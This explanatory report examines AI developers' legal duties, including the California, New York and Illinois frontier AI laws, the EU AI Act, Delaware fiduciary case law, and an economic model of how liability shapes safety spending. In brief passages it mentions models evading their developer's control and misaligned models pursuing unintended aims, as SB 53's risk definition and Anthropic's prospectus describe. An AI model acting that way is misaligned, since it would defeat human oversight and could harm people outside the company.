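# Whether AI developers owe duties beyond legal compliance, and how shareholder value constrains safety spending

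## What the law requires of AI developers and what it leaves to them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training them takes a great deal of investors' money, and the models can harm people who never bought them or agreed to their use. A model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or a novice make a weapon. Ethics, company law and economics all bear on how much the company should spend to prevent such harm, and on whether it will spend more than the law requires while its investors wait for a return.

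A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who own and run it, so it can hold property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. Its board of directors has final authority over the business and hires and dismisses the chief executive. Stockholders own shares of the corporation and usually vote to elect the board. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its accounts. The hospital's losses would be an externality unless the hospital sued the developer and won.

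The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead among American developers, and counts Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, among the others building frontier models. Two of the leaders are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, treats Anthropic's version as an experiment in corporate governance. The main American developers have these legal forms:

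- OpenAI: a PBC whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove.
- Anthropic: a PBC, listed on the stock market in November 2026, with a majority of directors elected by financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind: a subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with publicly traded stock.
- Meta: an ordinary corporation with publicly traded stock, in which the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes.
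- xAI: since February 2026 a part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation under Elon Musk's control.

### What a developer decides, and what safety costs

A developer first decides how large a model to train, on what data, and for which skills. After training, it decides how long to test the model and what would count as a bad result. It then decides how widely to release the model. It can keep the model for its own staff, give it to a few chosen partners, sell access over the internet while watching for misuse, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, a step it can't reverse.

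Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff that a company devotes to safety research, testing, security and monitoring, plus the revenue it gives up when it delays or restricts a model. The lost revenue can easily be the largest part. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, thirty more days of testing would delay $300 million of sales. How much of that the company loses for good depends on whether its customers wait or go to a rival. Company accounts don't record this amount. The other spending is hard to measure too, because security also protects trade secrets and a more reliable model is also a better product. Any figure a developer publishes for "safety" therefore needs careful reading.

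### Three layers of precaution

The law requires some precautions. In California, a developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, and a large developer's report must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. Few people would give a company moral credit for complying.

Other precautions come from the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to putting adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology. OpenAI wrote both that rule and the definition of "High".

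A developer can also take precautions that neither a statute nor its own framework requires. For example, a company might hold a model back for a month because its testers were uneasy, even though the model had passed every test the company had set. Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, comes close to this. The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Mythos to a handful of partners, under the name Project Glasswing, instead of putting it on general sale. No statute required Anthropic to do so, but it is less clear whether its own framework already called for it.

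Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks the promises in its own framework on catastrophic risk also breaks California law. The company must follow the framework while it is in force but may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule does not cover promises on other subjects, such as the share of computing power a company will give to safety research.

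### The rules as of December 2026

The five most important sets of rules come from three American states, the European Union and the White House. Only the California and EU laws already bind frontier developers in full. The table's state entries follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

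| Rules | Whom they cover | What they demand | Maximum penalty | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 1, 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A published framework, obedience to it, a report on each new model, incident reports | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
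| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus a filed statement of ownership | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles filings |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028) | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State Attorney General |
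| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Providers of such models on the EU market; extra duties for the most capable | Documentation; for the most capable models also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| US pre-release framework (since August 2026) | Reportedly, closed US models with leading hacking skills | Early access for the government, on a voluntary basis | None in the order behind it | No formal enforcer |

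The other two state laws follow the pattern of SB 53. Its threshold is 10^26 arithmetical operations in training, including any later fine-tuning. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's stock does not count as property damage, so the definition covers harm to outsiders rather than losses to shareholders.

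Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, the security of its unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must also send the state regular summaries of that internal risk. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It also may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. The civil penalty applies only to large developers.

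New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline for incident reports as a marked difference from California's law. The new state office can write further rules, which may matter more in the long run than anything in the statute. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence in form, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety.

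Illinois followed in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. The Illinois law bars outside auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on their findings. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will not build separate models for different states.

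The EU AI Act reaches further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then test the model, including by simulated attack, and "assess and mitigate" the risks it finds, so it must act on risks as well as describe them. The Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, but the Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which most of the large developers signed in 2025, requires each signatory to write a framework and justify its own criteria for acceptable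 risk.

The American federal government has instead called for a voluntary framework. Under the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. As Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out, the director of the National Security Agency, rather than a civilian regulator, decides which models qualify. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Citing people familiar with it, Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it exempts American models with downloadable weights, and that Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it because their models are not good enough at hacking. The framework was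 still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the questions without a public answer.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days after it was issued, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public until July. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, while a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The Center's description better fits how a company must now plan, since any developer would have read the request to OpenAI with Anthropic's case in mind. But a power to stop a release differs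 from a safety rule, because a developer cannot look up in advance what it would have to do to satisfy the government.

### Plans of the company's own making

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill for California legislators, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer could set its danger threshold very high, use no outside testers, report both facts accurately, and still comply. But it may not mislead the public about its risks or ignore the plan it has published. The published plan is useful because outsiders can compare it with other companies' plans, and an employee who sees the company break it can point to the specific commitment it violated.

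Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audit will partly address this objection from 2028. However, the auditor examines only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements and followed its own framework, so a developer could pass by faithfully carrying out a weak plan.

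Legislators in California and New York considered stronger bills than the ones they passed. California's bill at one point required outside audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The committee's analysis lists both among the provisions its sponsors gave up to meet opposition. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier RAISE bill that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if the developer itself determined that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act has no comparable limit on release. New York also cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

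For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million state penalty is about 80 minutes' revenue. The EU's fine of up to 3% of revenue could cost the same company $600 million. State penalties could add up over several violations, and a public finding that a developer had ignored its own safety plan might hurt it more than the fine. But the fines alone would not change many decisions about a month's delay.

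The legislatures of California and New York seem to have known how much they were leaving open. Both wrote in their findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Neither defined due care or set a penalty for failing to take it. Negligence law sets a general standard of reasonable care, and all three state laws leave existing duties of that kind in place. But a court applies that standard after someone has been harmed and sued, and must then decide what reasonable care meant for that model at that time. The standard therefore gives a board deciding whether to test for another month only a rough idea of how much testing is enough.

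## Whether company law requires directors to maximise profit

A board that delays a model for more tests is spending stockholders' money, and company law limits what it may spend that money on. In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer at a New York investment bank. Directors of a Delaware corporation must pursue its long-run value to stockholders. But Delaware's judges leave directors nearly free to decide what serves that aim, and this freedom covers most of the safety spending a board is likely to want.

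Laster (2024), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, sets out the rule in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Directors must try to make the corporation as valuable as they can over the long term for the benefit of its stockholders. The stockholders are its residual claimants, meaning that they own whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, lenders and suppliers. The law therefore requires directors to pursue shareholder value in good faith, but no court sets a level of profit that they must reach.

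Laster argues that directors should look a long way ahead, although many people think their duty is to maximise the current quarter's profit. Laster's reasons are that stockholders put in capital that the company never has to return, and that the company has no end date. In the *Airgas* case, for example, a Delaware court let a board refuse a takeover bid above the market price because the directors honestly believed the company was worth more. A quick sale can also serve long-run value, as in Laster's example of a maker of buggy whips that sells out to a competitor before the motor car catches on.

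Stock market pressure is separate from the legal duty, since investors can sell their shares or vote directors out without going to court. This pressure can be weak even where the legal duty applies in full. When McRitchie sued, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but controlled a majority of the votes, so other investors could not remove him, yet Meta's directors still owed them the ordinary duty. The legal duty is also distinct from management philosophies such as Milton Friedman's. His 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business argues that executives *ought* to pursue profit within the rules, but a director who disagrees still owes the duty.

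Laster also separates what directors should do, the standard of conduct, from the test a court applies when someone sues, the standard of review. Delaware courts use three main tests:

- Under the business judgment rule, the ordinary test, a court does not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors with no conflict of interest, provided that they could rationally have thought it good for the company.
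- Under enhanced scrutiny, which applies to takeover defences and sales of the company, directors must show that they acted reasonably and for a proper purpose.
- Under entire fairness, which applies when directors stand on both sides of a deal, they must prove that the deal was fair.

Directors have lost some of the most famous cases under the stricter tests, but those cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat a decision about safety testing.

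### Four rulings on what directors may aim at

The Michigan Supreme Court decided the oldest of the famous cases, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, in 1919, and its ruling does not bind Delaware's courts. Ford Motor had made almost $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held more than $52 million in cash. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, but Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, then declared that these would stop. Stockholders would keep a regular dividend worth about $1.2 million a year, and the remaining profit would go into expansion. Ford also cut the price of the car from $440 to $360, and newspapers quoted him as wanting "to employ still more men". John and Horace Dodge, brothers who owned a tenth of the stock, sued for a dividend and for an order to stop the expansion.

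The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a very large dividend. But it let Ford build his new plant on the River Rouge, which a lower court had forbidden. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that Ford had a sound business plan. High wages kept his workers on the assembly line and out of the unions, and the new plant would protect his near-monopoly. Saying so in court would have angered his workers and customers, so he spoke of doing good instead. Roe also cites scholars who read the ruling narrowly, including Einer Elhauge, who points out that the judges never made profit the directors' exclusive duty. The judges' refusal to stop the expansion supports the narrow reading, because they corrected how Ford divided the profits but left the running of the business to him.

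*Revlon* (1986), a Delaware Supreme Court decision, is stricter but covers only the sale of a company. As Laster recounts it, Revlon was resisting a bid from Pantry Pride and had swapped some of its stockholders' shares for notes, a form of debt, as part of its defence. It then agreed to sell itself to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, for $57.25 a share. Pantry Pride had bid $56.25 and promised to top any rival, but Revlon gave Forstmann terms that ended the auction. In return, Forstmann agreed to support the price of the notes, which had fallen. The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. It reasoned that a board may look after lenders, workers or customers if stockholders stand to gain from it, but once the board has decided to sell for cash, its job is to get the best price.

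Directors selling an ordinary AI company for cash could therefore hardly accept a lower bid because the buyer promised more safety testing. PBC directors may weigh such a promise, since the Court of Chancery ruled in July 2026 that they need not maximise stockholder value in a sale (summarised in Wachtell Lipton, 2026). *Revlon* does not govern when either kind of company releases a product.

Chandler (2010), the ruling in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, comes closest to addressing a company with a public mission. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for 28.4% of the company, of which $16 million went to Newmark and Buckmaster. Three years later eBay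 launched a competing site in the United States. The two men responded with a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for an outsider to buy more shares, and a share issue that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just below what it needed to elect a director. They also changed the board's election rules.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way of protecting Craigslist's culture after their deaths. Chandler cancelled both the pill and the share issue but let the election rules stand. He accepted that the two men sincerely did not think Craigslist should maximise stockholders' wealth, but found that this was no defence once they had formed a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money. He wrote that the "Inc." after the company name "has to mean at least" that directors must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

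The judge's remedy in *eBay v. Newmark* was much narrower than his language suggested. He did not order Craigslist to charge for its free listings or take other advertising, and he reviewed the poison pill under enhanced scrutiny rather than the business judgment rule. Boatright (2017), in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, argues that the result reflects unusual features of the case that Craigslist and similar companies could have avoided. If the founders had defended free listings as the source of the site's popularity and left eBay's shares alone, they would probably have faced little legal risk.

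In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta stockholder James McRitchie argued that the company's directors should serve stockholders as owners of whole portfolios, and so must consider harm outside Meta. He said most investors own shares in many companies. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. If Meta raised its own profit by damaging the wider economy, he reasoned, these investors would lose more on their other holdings than they gained on Meta. The same argument would apply to an AI developer whose model helped criminals rob banks, since most of its large stockholders would own bank shares too.

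Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duty to stockholders as owners of that one company, and may weigh harm to others only as a means to the company's own long-run value. He called externalities a serious concern but thought company law the wrong tool for reducing them, since Delaware is a small state and a company that disliked strict rules could incorporate elsewhere. He also drew on an objection by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that if directors managed for investors' whole portfolios, their companies might compete less and charge more, which would benefit the portfolios but harm everyone else.

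The ruling comes from a trial court, so a higher court could in principle reject it in a later case, but it rests on decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court, including *Revlon*. The duty it describes is a default that founders can change, so a developer that keeps the standard charter has in effect chosen that duty. Laster set out three ways to write a different duty into a company's charter, and drafted a clause confining a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the whole economy.

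### How much safety spending the business judgment rule protects

A stockholder who sues an AI developer's directors for spending too much on safety can get past the business judgment rule only by showing that they had a conflict of interest, did not inform themselves or acted in bad faith. Otherwise the spending needs only a rational link to the company's value. Chandler listed charitable gifts, higher wages and the promotion of a company's culture among the choices that courts will not question if they have such a link.

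Directors can easily find a rational link between AI safety spending and shareholder benefit. Banks and hospitals may prefer a supplier whose models have a clean record. Researchers who worry about the technology may refuse to work for a careless employer. An alarmed government can block a model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. The board does not have to quantify these benefits, and it keeps its protection even if they never materialise.

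Many Delaware charters also protect directors from having to pay damages for mere carelessness. Jeffrey Gordon and Jack Coffee, two law professors whose articles Laster discusses, think the combined protection is wide enough to cover directors who in practice weigh the harm to investors' other holdings, as long as they can offer credible business reasons. If they are right, a board can do much of what McRitchie wanted, though he could not force it to.

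The business judgment rule equally protects boards that spend little on safety. Meta's board cited $5 billion of spending on safety when it opposed stockholder proposals in 2022. McRitchie pointed out that the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own stock in 2021. A court applying the rule would have no reason to raise or lower that ratio.

### The duty to monitor and the ban on profitable lawbreaking

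Directors have much less freedom over whether the company obeys the law. Meson traces their duty of oversight through five Delaware cases. *Caremark* (1996) established that directors can be liable if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Either failure must amount to bad faith; negligence is not enough. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) placed the duty under loyalty, so charter clauses that excuse carelessness do not protect directors who breach it.

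*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding, after two decades in which it had looked easy to meet. Three people had died after a listeria outbreak at an ice-cream maker whose board had no committee or regular reporting process for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the stockholders' suit go ahead, even though they had not shown that the board ignored a specific warning. Directors must themselves monitor a risk that is "mission-critical", meaning central to the company's business or its legal obligations, and cannot rely on managers to bring it up. In *Boeing* (2021) the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to aircraft safety. No Boeing board committee was in charge of safety, managers did not regularly brief the directors on it, and the board did not act even after a deadly crash in 2018. *McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to senior officers within their own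 areas of responsibility.

Directors also may not break the law to increase profit. According to Laster, a director who knowingly has the company seek profit by breaking the law is disloyal to it, however large the profit. Laster rejects the view of some Chicago School economists and lawyers that a company may treat a fine as a price and break a regulation whenever the profit exceeds the penalty.

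If a developer's new model would earn $10 million a day, releasing it a week before publishing the report that California's SB 53 requires would bring in $70 million and risk a fine of at most $1 million for that violation. Directors who approved the early release because the gain exceeded the fine would breach their duty of loyalty and could personally owe damages. But if the report is ready and accurately states that testers saw worrying behaviour they could not explain, the directors may release the model at once or wait, provided that the release would break neither the law nor the company's own safety framework. The business judgment rule protects them either way.

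Directors must obey the law but can choose whether to take precautions beyond it, so the exact content of legislation is unusually important. SB 53 requires a large developer to keep its published promises on catastrophic risk, so a director who knowingly approves a breach of those promises is approving a violation of the law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the board to promise less.

The oversight duty gives the public only limited protection. Only the company, or stockholders suing on its behalf, can enforce it, and any damages go to the company. A hospital that lost its data to an AI-assisted attack would need another ground for suing. Directors can also meet the duty and still make the wrong decision, because the duty covers whether they monitored a risk and responded honestly, not how much risk they accepted.

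### Whether the duty reaches AI risk

Several writers want to apply these duties to AI, though mostly to companies that use it. Meson argues that a decision to deploy an AI system can trigger the oversight duty before the company switches the system on. He would apply the duty to uses at the core of a business, such as a bank's checks for money laundering. He says directors need not understand how a language model works, but they must be able to show a serious process for supervising it. Following the legal scholar Pierluigi Matera, he argues that AI changes the evidence directors use to prove their good faith but leaves the *Caremark* standard unchanged.

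Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that courts defer to directors because directors exercise human judgment, and that a board exercises none when it merely adopts the output of a system it cannot question. They would therefore keep the deference only where AI informs the directors' judgment and does not replace it. They say courts may come to expect "AI due care", which consists of technical literacy, forward-looking risk management and respect for the rule of law. They also warn that the EU AI Act's documentation requirements could reduce oversight to completing files with little thought.

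None of the five cases that Meson describes involved AI, and his claim goes further than they support for most users of the technology. It fits a frontier developer better than the bank he has in mind. A model that might help someone build a weapon is as central to its developer's business as uncontaminated ice cream was to the company in *Marchand*. A developer's board that had no committee for such risks and received no regular reports on them would look much like Boeing's. But detailed safety regulation already covered food and aircraft, so the directors in those cases had legal standards to monitor against. An AI developer's board has fewer standards, and many of them come from the company's own framework.

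Even a court that accepted the extension would ask whether the board had a working system and took its warnings seriously. Directors who heard their testers' concerns, discussed them for an afternoon and then released the model would probably meet that standard.

### A 90-day delay

A hypothetical delayed release shows how these rules work together. An ordinary Delaware corporation with no controlling stockholder has finished a model that would bring in $10 million a day in sales. The model has passed every test that the law and the company's framework require, but some testers remain uneasy. The directors, none of whom has a conflict of interest, read the testers' report and an estimate of what a delay would cost, then vote to wait 90 days. The delay postpones $900 million of sales. Suppose that a third of those sales go to rivals permanently and, for simplicity, that they would have been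 pure profit. The stockholders are then $300 million worse off, and one of them sues.

If the minutes record that the board acted to protect the brand, the directors should win easily. A serious accident could drive away business customers, and directors can rationally decide that reducing that risk is worth $300 million. The suit would probably fail before trial. It would fail even if the extra tests found nothing, since the rule protects honest decisions that turn out badly.

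Avoiding liability is at least as safe a reason, because it concerns the stockholders' own money. If the directors believe that more testing would cut the chance of a $30 billion legal bill from 2% to 1%, the expected saving is 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million, which just covers the cost of the delay. Their percentages would be guesses, but a judge applying the business judgment rule would not redo the calculation. The testers' report also counts in the board's favour, because by delaying, the directors are responding to the kind of warning they must not ignore under the oversight cases.

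Suppose the minutes state that the delay will cost the company $300 million, that the board expects the company to gain nothing from it, and that the directors accept the loss for the benefit of humanity. This board is at serious legal risk, and the directors could personally face a claim for the $300 million. Chandler refused to accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" did not aim at stockholders' wealth. He was reviewing a poison pill under a stricter test, so a court is less certain to apply his words to a product launch. But Laster reasoned that directors who knowingly pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith, and neither the business judgment rule nor the usual charter clause protects bad faith.

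In all three versions the company does the same thing for the same 90 days, and only the recorded reason differs. Any competent lawyer would advise the third board to add a sentence about reputation. In most cases the directors could honestly agree to it, because a public disaster would usually do severe damage to the company that caused it. But the sentence must be true. After hearing nine days of evidence, Chandler decided that Craigslist's talk of culture was a fiction and found that the founders had acted out of resentment towards eBay. Directors whose private emails contradicted their minutes could expect a court to reject their stated reasons too.

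An honest business reason also becomes harder to give as the cost rises or the company's own exposure falls. A board could easily defend a ninety-day delay. But if it permanently shelved its best model over a harm that nobody could make the company pay for, it would have little justification except the benefit to humanity.

British law reaches nearly the same result. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders). The director must also "have regard" to other matters, including the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, the company's effect on the community and the environment, and its reputation for high standards. A British board must therefore consider the public, which a Delaware board is merely allowed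 to do. Even so, the goal remains the shareholders' benefit, and members of the public cannot sue to enforce the section. A British board could delay the model to protect the company's brand or avoid liability, but it could not knowingly sacrifice shareholders' interests for the good of humanity unless the company's constitution gave it a purpose beyond their benefit.

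## The argument that profit-seeking companies follow only enforceable rules

Company law leaves a board nearly free to spend more on safety than any regulation demands, as long as it has an honest business reason. A common argument about AI holds that boards will rarely use this freedom:

1. A company run for shareholder value picks the level of safety that maximises its own value.
2. Harm to outsiders counts in that choice only as far as it returns to the company as a cost.
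3. Only enforceable rules return the cost reliably. These include regulations with penalties and the duty to compensate victims.
4. The company's safety spending therefore follows enforcement, and is low wherever enforcement is weak.

Robert Armstrong makes the argument most directly, in the Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (2026). He writes that AI companies will maximise returns to shareholders "up to the limits set by law", and that corporations pay for externalities only when someone forces them to. Armstrong credits the profit motive with making people free and prosperous, and thinks it usually serves the common good. He concludes that citizens will have to manage some AI risks through law. He would rely on liability more than on a duty to warn, so that investors have their own money at stake.

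In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, reaches a similar view from the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. He compares business to a badly refereed football match in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half to survive. He also rejects the idea that stockholders, as residual claimants, are paid only after everyone else. He argues that in practice companies pay out profits for years, and stockholders keep the money even if the company never compensates for the damage it did.

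Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks led to today's AI models, told the BBC in December 2024 that only government regulation could force the big companies to do more safety research (Common Dreams, *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*). He told Fortune in 2025 that, for the companies' owners, short-term profit was driving the research.

Economists are less sure that profit-seeking does this much damage. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of leading financial economists in which 47% disagreed that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities and only 30% agreed. The paper links this confidence to an assumption that lawsuits, regulation and reputation rarely all fail at once.

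### The premises one by one

Delaware law requires directors to pursue shareholder value but lets them judge how, so the claim that companies pick the value-maximising level of safety must rest on incentives. Armstrong expects investors to push out any chief executive who is too cautious, because they have put in enormous sums and want a high return, and the industry will soon need more of their money. On this account, nobody at the company has to calculate the most profitable level of safety, because investors remove anyone who goes far above it.

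If a company maximises its own value, harm to others can matter to it only through the effect on that value. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, finds this approach in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing. The prospectus covers job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes, but only as possible costs to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about how Anthropic makes decisions, because any company, even one that cared only about humanity, would have to use its prospectus to tell investors what they might lose.

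Some of the harm would fall on the developer itself. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned investors that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, could undermine that work. A developer would pay to prevent such damage even if no rule required it, and some of the same precautions would protect outsiders.

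The most disputable claim in this argument is that only enforceable rules reliably make companies pay for the harm they cause. Enforceable rules include more than the AI statutes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that tort law, under which people can sue for wrongful injury, almost certainly already applies to frontier developers for at least some harms, and calls it America's default way of governing them. But a lawsuit makes a company pay only if the victims notice the harm, trace it to the company and prove their case, and the company has enough money to pay them. A hospital may never learn which model criminals used to break into its computers. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people developing chemical or biological weapons, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes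 90 pages to risk* (2026). After an attack with such a weapon, the developer would argue in court that the attacker, rather than the model, had caused the deaths.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than the claim that companies do only what the law requires. A company that fears a lawsuit will take many precautions that no statute lists. Its spending on them depends on the expected penalty, which is the amount it would lose for causing harm multiplied by the chance that it has to pay.

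### How much safety an expected penalty buys

A small model, adapted from the one that Shavell (1986) built in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, turns the argument into numbers. Let *s* be a company's safety spending and *p₀* the chance of an accident if it spends nothing. Each extra dollar lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before it:

p(s) = p₀·exp(−ks)

The constant *k* measures how well the spending works. If an accident would cost the company *L*, its total expected cost is s + p(s)·L. The company keeps spending until one more dollar of safety saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when k·p₀·L·exp(−ks) = 1. Solving for *s* gives the level it chooses, where ln is the natural logarithm:

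s* = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·L)

The following inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Without safety spending, the chance of an accident is 1%. With *k* at 1 per $1 billion, each additional $1 billion of safety spending cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. An accident would do $2,000 billion of harm, but the company has only $300 billion of reachable assets, meaning assets that victims could collect. There is a 50% chance that a court would hold the company liable, so it expects an accident to cost it $150 billion.

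| Situation | Loss counted per accident | Safety spending | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of liability | $150 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.67% |
| The same, but customers worth $100 billion leave if the courts do not act | $200 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.50% |
| Certain liability | $300 billion | $1.1 billion | 0.33% |
| All harm counted, as society would want | $2,000 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.05% |

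In the first case, the company spends $2.6 billion less than society would want. Spending that extra money would cut the expected harm from about $13.3 billion to $1 billion, but the company does not spend it because almost all of the savings would go to other people.

Even if courts always held the company liable, its safety spending would rise only to $1.1 billion, which would not close the gap, because the company cannot lose more than it has. The risk of losing customers raises spending from $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion. Losing customers adds to the company's losses only when the courts do not act, because a full judgment would already have taken everything.

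As long as the company spends anything on safety, its shortfall equals (1/k)·ln(total harm ÷ the company's expected loss). The shortfall therefore depends on how well safety spending works and on the share of the harm that the company expects to bear, here 7.5%. It does not depend on *p₀*, so people who disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 10% should still agree on how far the company falls short in this model.

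Small penalties can have no effect on safety spending. If the chance of liability fell to one in three, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the formula would give zero spending, because even the first dollar spent on safety would save the company no more than a dollar. Above $100 billion, each doubling of the expected loss adds about $0.7 billion of spending.

Real developers don't know *p₀* or *k* precisely, and one that badly overestimated the danger it posed might spend more than $3.0 billion. The model still shows the direction of the incentives and why stricter courts help less than one might hope.

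### Harm larger than the company

The cap in the example is what Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called the judgment-proof problem. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the risk as if the harm were $30,000, since he can't lose the rest. Shavell's corporate example is an electricity utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may train its operators too little. It may also build a plant it wouldn't have built if it had to cover the whole loss. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be training a model that is worthwhile to the developer only because other people bear most of the risk.

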